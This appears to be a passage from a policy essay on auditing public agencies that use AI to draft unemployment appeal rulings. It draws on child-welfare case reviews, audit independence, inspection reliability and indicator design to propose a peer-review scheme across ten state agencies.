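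An agency can shape what a log shows without entering anything false. It can set the timer to run whenever a file is open, even if nobody is reading it, or count a changed comma as an override. It can let referees approve 20 drafts with one click and record the same time for each. If it deletes entries after 30 days, auditors who come once a year will see only the last month's entries. Some of these settings may be the supplier's defaults, which the agency never considered.

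A supervisor could reduce the problem by defining in advance what counts as an "opened" or "changed" draft and receiving a copy of each entry as the system creates it. The agency could not then change an entry later without creating a mismatch with the supervisor's copy. But the supervisor still could not tell from the copy whether the referee was at the desk.

### A check of review times

Suppose DETR reports that referees spend an average of 20 minutes reviewing each draft, which is within the range that Nevada officials predicted. Its log confirms the figure. The supervisor then asks for the staffing records, and finds that a typical referee works 450 minutes a day, holds 15 hearings of 25 minutes each and signs 15 rulings (all these numbers are invented). The time available for review is

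(working time − time on other duties) ÷ number of rulings = (450 − 375) ÷ 15 = 5 minutes

At twenty minutes per ruling, the referee would need 300 minutes a day, but she has only 75. The reported average is impossible unless she works almost four extra hours a day or reviews drafts during hearings.

The individual log entries show how the report and the log can agree. On one day, the referee approved 14 drafts after four minutes each. She opened another in the morning, left it open through several hearings and approved it 244 minutes later. The 15 reviews took 56 + 244 = 300 minutes, so the average is exactly 20 minutes. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, is four minutes.

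| Source | Review time per draft |
|---|---|
| Agency's report | 20 minutes |
| Log, average | 20 minutes |
| Log, median | 4 minutes |
| Staffing records, maximum possible average | 5 minutes |

Nobody has falsified a record here, and the manager who wrote the report may have copied the average in good faith. A supervisor who compared the report only with the log's average would have found no problem. The staffing records show the problem because the agency uses them to pay people and schedule hearings, so inflating the figures would cost it money or disrupt its work.

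The check shows that the reported time is wrong, but not that the reviews were poor. Four minutes may be enough for a simple appeal if the referee has just held the hearing. Such errors may not always make oversight look better, because rules that fund more staff when average review times are short would give the agency a reason to report less time than referees actually spend.

### Who appoints and pays AI auditors

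Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. So far, AI laws and pledges have done more to increase the number of audits than to change who hires the auditor.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has a registry of auditors. Neither measure removes the conflict of interest if a company can still choose a lenient auditor from the approved list and replace a strict one. Gujarat's old system had compulsory audits and certified auditors, and it still produced false readings.

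Voluntary commitments leave companies with more control. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but no law requires the companies to follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An invited evaluator depends on the company for access, even if someone else pays the evaluator's salary. This dependence can also limit what the public learns, as it did when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's review.

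Auditors' access varies just as much as their independence. Bodkin and colleagues compare several existing schemes and proposals:

- *ISO/IEC 42001* is an international standard for managing AI, under which OpenAI and Anthropic both hold certificates. Its auditors check whether management processes exist, which is close to the checklist approach to human oversight.
- *AEF-1*, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a voluntary standard that lets outside evaluators show how independent they were and what access they had. It covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but does not require access to the software code, the development process or the staff.
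- *AI assurance levels*, proposed by Brundage and colleagues in 2026, run from AAL-1, which gives limited assurance, to AAL-4, which gives very high assurance. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would have deep access for at least several months, including the authority to interview staff about how processes work in practice.
- *Licensed private regulators*, proposed by Hadfield and Clark in 2026, would verify that AI developers comply with the law. The government would license these firms and require developers to use them.

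The assurance levels would address a weakness of document reviews, since an auditor who may interview staff can find out that nobody follows a written policy. Bodkin and colleagues' proposed comprehension audits go further by testing what staff understand. But even full access will not help if auditors have a financial reason to ignore what they find. Gujarat's auditors could already enter the plants and take samples from the pipes and chimneys.

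Gujarat's regulator could already punish lenient auditors through its certificates, as a government license would let the state do, but it also needed reliable evidence of which auditors had reported falsely. The re-checks supplied that evidence. An AI regulator could get similar evidence by sending a second auditor, whom the company neither chose nor paid, to repeat a random share of the first auditor's work. At an agency like DETR, the second auditor would need the individual log entries and staffing records as well as the published average, and permission to ask the referee why one draft had stayed open for four hours.

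## Peer review of sampled cases and planned revision of indicators

When an auditor asks why a draft stayed open for four hours, a referee from another agency could probably judge the answer better than the auditor. The OMC's committee reviews also relied on peers, but they became a ritual in which officials discussed each government's account of itself. Reviewers for child-welfare agencies in the US states of Alabama and Utah had more evidence, because they took a random sample of cases, read the files and questioned the people involved.

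### The Quality Service Review

Child-welfare agencies decide whether children at risk of abuse or neglect can stay with their parents or need another home. Many American agencies have done this so badly that courts ordered reforms. *Legal Accountability in the Service-Based Welfare State* (Noonan, Sabel and Simon, 2008) reports that these orders usually relied on deadlines and counts. Utah settled a lawsuit on such terms in 1994. Over the next four years, its child-welfare agency's funding and number of caseworkers each grew by more than half, but the agency made almost no progress on most of the agreed measures. A monitoring panel complained that the agency cared more about paperwork than about the quality of its work with families.

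Alabama had settled a similar lawsuit in 1992 with an order based mainly on principles. To find out whether caseworkers followed them, the state used the Quality Service Review (QSR), a seven-step process that Utah later adopted. Reviewers using the QSR judge whether the plan for a child suits the child's needs, whereas an ordinary audit checks whether the file contains a current plan.

1. *Drawing the cases.* Each year Utah took 72 of about 1,500 cases in Salt Lake City and 24 in each of four smaller regions. The draw was random but balanced, for instance between older and younger children, and included no more than one case per caseworker.
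2. *Choosing the reviewers.* Two people review each case, and at least one must be experienced. New reviewers ideally practise on written cases until their scores match those of veterans. While a court supervised the agency, one reviewer often worked for the court's monitor and the other for the agency.
3. *Reading and interviewing.* The pair spend about two days on a case. They read the file, then interview the child, the family, any foster parents, and professionals such as teachers.
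4. *Scoring.* They give 21 scores from 1 to 6, where 4 is the lowest acceptable. Eleven concern the family's situation over the past 30 days, and ten concern the agency's work over the past 90. A case with an unacceptable safety score fails, however good its average.
5. *Comparing scores.* The reviewers meet to explain their scores to each other and settle differences.
6. *Talking to staff.* The pair discuss their findings with the caseworker and supervisor. The whole group then meets the region's staff to work out what the cases have in common.
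7. *Changing practice.* Managers use the findings to revise training, guidelines and staffing.

The meeting between reviewers can overturn a favourable judgement. In one Utah case, two reviewers praised a team for helping a school learn to restrain an autistic teenager safely when he became upset. The school had recently restrained him five times. Another reviewer, who had experience with older autistic children, pointed out that the boy had fewer outbursts at home, although he spent more time there. Perhaps the school was restraining him too quickly or missing what upset him. The team had not considered this, so the reviewers lowered its score. A written report could truthfully have listed the restraint training as a success.

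The findings also led Utah's agency to revise its guidelines. Its analysts noticed that children placed with relatives were doing worse than other foster children. Further reviews showed that staff had favoured relatives too strongly, then given them too little training and support. The agency's director told Noonan and colleagues that results had noticeably improved after the revision.

### Evidence on results, consistency and cost

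Noonan and colleagues acknowledge that they have only impressionistic evidence that the model improves performance. They were also sympathetic observers, since all three had served as reviewers in Utah and Sabel had helped develop the theory of experimentalist governance. Their figures for Utah's Northern region, which give the percentage of sampled cases that reviewers rated acceptable, show how much the review can establish.

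| Northern region, Utah | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's work overall | 58% | 83% | 96% |
| Teamwork around the family | 42% | 75% | 83% |
| Child's prospects of a permanent home | 42% | 71% | 88% |
| Child's situation overall | 100% | 96% | 100% |

In yearly reviews of 24 cases, the number in which the agency's overall score was acceptable rose from 14 to 23, which is unlikely to be chance. Small changes mean little, because each case is worth about four percentage points. The children's overall rating started at 100%, so it could not rise to reflect any benefit from better casework, although their prospects of a permanent home did improve. The agency needed an overall score of 80% for its work to leave court supervision, so its own officials had a reason to be generous when they were among the reviewers.

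Noonan and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of the QSR. It does not adjust for how difficult the cases are, so an agency that takes in children at lower risk tends to score better. It also provides little information about how the children fare years later.

The QSR is designed less to produce precise percentages than to draw enough cases for any widespread problem to turn up at least once. A random sample of 24 cases has a 92% chance of including a fault that affects 10% of cases, but only a 38% chance of including one that affects 2%.

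Complete records are better for finding a fault confined to a few teams. The Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General's *A Performance Audit of the Division of Child and Family Services* (2026) examined whether investigators had met their deadlines for seeing a child in person. Investigators missed the deadline in just over 3,200 cases in a year, or 13.7%. In the Orem office they missed it in 27% of cases, and all but five of the office's 149 late visits came from the teams of two supervisors. The audit shows that a simple deadline can still be a useful indicator if someone follows up the results. It does not show that the QSR failed, because the QSR did not cover initial investigations and Utah had replaced it by then.

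Consistency between reviewers is hard to judge from the scores they settle on after a discussion, because a confident colleague can persuade the others. Agreement between pairs who score the same case separately is stronger evidence. A second body can also repeat some of the reviews. In the 1990s, the Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General (1999) tracked how often it disagreed with the state's case reviewers, who then mostly checked whether staff had followed procedures.

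The main burden is staff time. With two reviewers spending two days on each case, Utah's 168 cases took about 670 working days a year, not counting training, travel and meetings. *Counting is Not Enough* (2011), by the Annie E. Casey Foundation and the Center for the Study of Social Policy, drew on a survey of 24 states and localities that used some form of case review. To save money, some had replaced visits with telephone interviews, stopped writing an account of each case, or stopped discussing the findings with the caseworker. Many participants considered that discussion essential. They widely agreed that the reviews were valuable, but the study covered only places that had chosen to use them, and it called for more compelling evidence that better review scores lead to better outcomes for children.

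The federal government runs a similar review with fewer cases. According to the Administration for Children and Families, its 2018 review of Utah used 65 cases from three counties. *The Trouble with CFSRs* (2025), by NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes unnecessary foster care, criticizes the federal reviews for tiny samples and subjective scoring by people who may lack objectivity. The group relies on detailed case reviews by Alabama's court-appointed monitor, so it does not reject case reviews altogether. Its objection is strongest when officials use a few dozen cases to grade a whole state. *Counting is Not Enough* reports that some states said they used the federal form between federal visits so that they could "teach to the test".

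### Public lists and confidential ratings

Alabama and Utah reviewed their cases under a court's supervision. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering, relies instead on pressure from governments and markets. Its members assess one another, and since 2013 they have rated both whether a country has adopted the required laws and whether its measures work. This exposes symbolic compliance, because a country can get good marks for its legislation and poor ones for enforcing it.

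The Task Force publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks often treat customers from those countries as riskier, so a listing can make trade and borrowing harder. This gives governments a reason to reform, but also to lobby the assessors and rehearse for their visit. Even a rating of effectiveness depends partly on evidence that the government supplies, and more prosecutions do not necessarily mean less money laundering. The new ratings began between the two rounds of the shell-company experiment, which found no clear improvement in firms' checks.

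After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to review each plant, including staff from other companies. Its ratings are confidential, so staff can discuss a fault without publicizing it. The industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad review still costs the operator money. The operators also have a strong reason to be strict with each other, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

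Outsiders, however, have to trust an industry's judgement of itself. It is also hard to say how much the institute has improved safety, because the federal regulator inspects the same plants. Benefits agencies could copy the confidential ratings more easily than they could recreate the shared danger. A wrong ruling in Nevada does little harm to an agency in Ohio, unless both stand to lose their AI tools when reviews miss such errors.

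### Broad standards and precise rules

Reviewers also need criteria, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *Politics of Legalism*, found that more precise criteria do not necessarily produce more consistent ratings. They compared nursing-home inspection in Australia, which used 31 broad standards, with inspection in the United States, which used a much longer list of precise rules. Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues (1991), in *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services*, had already run 19 tests on the Australian ratings and found very strong support for their reliability, though they had doubts about some standards.

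Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe a "reliability paradox", in which making one part of the law more reliable can make the whole less so. To see one way this can happen, suppose a home breaks ten of 300 precise rules. Two inspectors each have time to check only 60 rules, and they choose different sets. Each finds two violations on average, and usually they find none in common. Their reports look inconsistent even if they would agree about every individual rule. With 30 broad standards, both inspectors could rate all of them.

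A long list can also leave an agency unsure what to do first. New Jersey's 2004 plan for reforming child welfare had about 250 enforceable elements. Noonan and colleagues report that the first review found the state falling short on most of them, and that the monitoring panel then advised it to concentrate on a few fundamentals.

The nursing-home comparison has limits. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, and the Australian study tested validity less thoroughly than reliability. The two countries also differed in more than the length of their rules. And precise indicators vary greatly in reliability. *Inter-rater reliability of nursing home quality indicators in the U.S* compared the judgements of research nurses with those of the homes' own nurses, using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 for tube feeding, which nurses can see,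 0.39 for infections, and 0.23 for whether residents had little or no activity, which requires nurses to decide what counts as an activity.

For AI oversight, this suggests using precise indicators for events that leave a clear trace, such as a deadline or a changed draft, and a few broad questions for matters of judgement. Whether a referee understood the evidence is a matter of judgement, and splitting that question into 50 checkboxes would probably not make the answers more consistent.

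### Several measures, with some held back

Agencies can game even a broad question. David Manheim, who helped classify the variants of Goodhart's law, recommends using several measures and sometimes changing them or keeping them secret. With several measures, gaming one may not improve the others. For example, an agency can raise its average review time by leaving files open, but this will not help it catch planted errors.

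A supervisor who averages the measures can miss a serious failure. If an agency scores 6 out of 6 for training, 6 for written reasons and 1 for catching wrong drafts, its average is 4.3, which would be acceptable on the QSR's scale. The QSR's rule for safety avoids this problem, and a supervisor could apply the same rule to wrong rulings.

Keeping a measure secret makes it harder to game, but also makes it harder for an agency to know what to improve. It would also be unfair to punish the agency under a rule it could not have known. As a compromise, the supervisor can publish a pool of 12 measures in advance and draw four by lot after the year ends. The agency then knows every measure it might be judged on and cannot safely neglect any of them. After the draw, the supervisor publishes the four results and how it calculated them. This method suits measures that the supervisor can calculate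 from existing records, but would not work for interviews about cases that staff have forgotten.

### Revising a measure without losing the record

Measures also need to change when they turn out to be pointless. Utah's first settlement required a mental health assessment for every child, including infants, and changing this took a long time. Experimentalist governance already includes periodic revision. Fixing the revision date in advance makes it harder for an agency to escape a bad result by getting the measure changed, or for a supervisor to hide a bad trend by switching measures early.

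Revising an indicator breaks its time series. Utah's version of the QSR covered 130 cases in its last year as the state's main measure, according to Utah Office of Service Review's *Qualitative Case Review and Case Process Reviews Annual Report* (2022). The state then moved to a review based on the federal form, which rates each item as a strength or as needing improvement. This was sensible, since the federal government expects every state to use the form. But Utah Office of Service Review's *OSR Annual Report FY2023* (2023) treats that year's results, including a positive rating for teamwork in 62% of cases, as a new baseline. The Northern region had scored 83% for teamwork in 2007, but comparing the two figures doesn't show whether teamwork got worse, because the form, the scale and the area had all changed.

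As with the Census Bureau's change of question, the remedy is to run the old and new measures side by side for a while. Suppose reviewers score the same 300 rulings with both sets of questions and find 84% acceptable on the old measure but only 72% on the new one. The next year they use only the new measure, and 75% are acceptable. Comparing 84% with 75% would suggest a fall of nine points. Because the measures overlapped for a year, reviewers can instead compare 75% with 72% and see a rise of three points. The old measure would probably have shown about 87%.

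That estimate assumes the 12-point gap stays the same, but it may not. If agencies had learned to game the old questions, part of the gap was inflation, and the gap will shrink as they learn to game the new ones. The supervisor should therefore attach no consequences to the new measure during the overlap, so that it works as an audit test of the old one. The supervisor could also keep using the old questions on a small sample for a few more years. Scoring a ruling twice adds little work once the reviewers have read the file and held the interviews.

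The two reviews overlapped in Utah, where reviewers had used the federal form under federal oversight since 2020 while the older review continued. The 2023 report compares the new results with earlier ones from the same form, but not with results from the older review.

### Ten agencies and 300 rulings

Suppose ten state unemployment agencies, including DETR, use AI to draft rulings on appeals and agree to review one another's work. Every year they review a random sample of 30 signed rulings from each agency.

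A small joint office funded by the ten legislatures draws the sample from a complete list of rulings. It compares the total with the number of appeals filed, so that an agency cannot leave out awkward cases. It waits until a week before the visit to tell the agency which rulings it has chosen.

Each ruling has two reviewers, a referee from another agency who knows the work and a lawyer from outside the ten agencies who knows the law of the state under review. The office arranges the agencies in a ring, so that Nevada reviews Ohio, Ohio reviews Oregon and so on until the tenth agency reviews Nevada. No agency reviews its own reviewer, which prevents the simplest exchange of favours. The office changes the order each year.

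The reviewers first read the hearing record and decide the appeal themselves, without seeing the AI draft, which could mislead them as easily as it misled the referee. They then compare their decision with the ruling and interview the referee and, if willing, the claimant. They score four broad questions from 1 to 6:

- Was the outcome right?
- Did the referee understand the evidence?
- Did the referee check the draft against the record?
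- Did the claimant have a fair chance to be heard?

A ruling with a wrong outcome fails, whatever its other scores. A second pair of reviewers separately scores 30 of the 300 rulings, and the office publishes how often the pairs agree. If each reviewer spends half a day per ruling, the main review takes 300 working days, 15 from each agency.

Suppose the reviewers find 36 wrong rulings, or 12%, and six of them are DETR's. With only 30 DETR rulings in the sample, the 95% interval around its 20% error rate runs from about 8% to 39%. Even if all ten agencies had the same true error rate of 12%, there would be a 79% chance of finding six or more wrong rulings in at least one agency's sample. The office should therefore publish no ranking. It publishes the overall rate with its interval of about 9% to 16%, a description of the faults at each agency with anonymous examples, and each agency's reply.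 It keeps the referees' names confidential.

Every claimant who wrongly lost benefits gets a new hearing, and DETR has two months to explain its errors and propose a remedy. If most of the errors came from drafts that overlooked medical letters, the joint office later draws another 100 appeals that involve medical evidence. If 20 of those rulings are also wrong, the interval for the error rate would be about 13% to 29%, which is much stronger evidence of a serious problem. The state would then suspend AI drafts for such appeals until a new sample shows an improvement.

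Before suspending the drafts, the state could ask whether the agency had found the problem itself and begun a plausible correction. Alabama's court asked this about each failure when it ended its supervision in 2007. If DETR had already spotted the overlooked letters and told referees to check for them, it could keep the tool for a few more months while the office drew another sample. An agency that reports its own faults would then be better off than one that waits for reviewers to find them.
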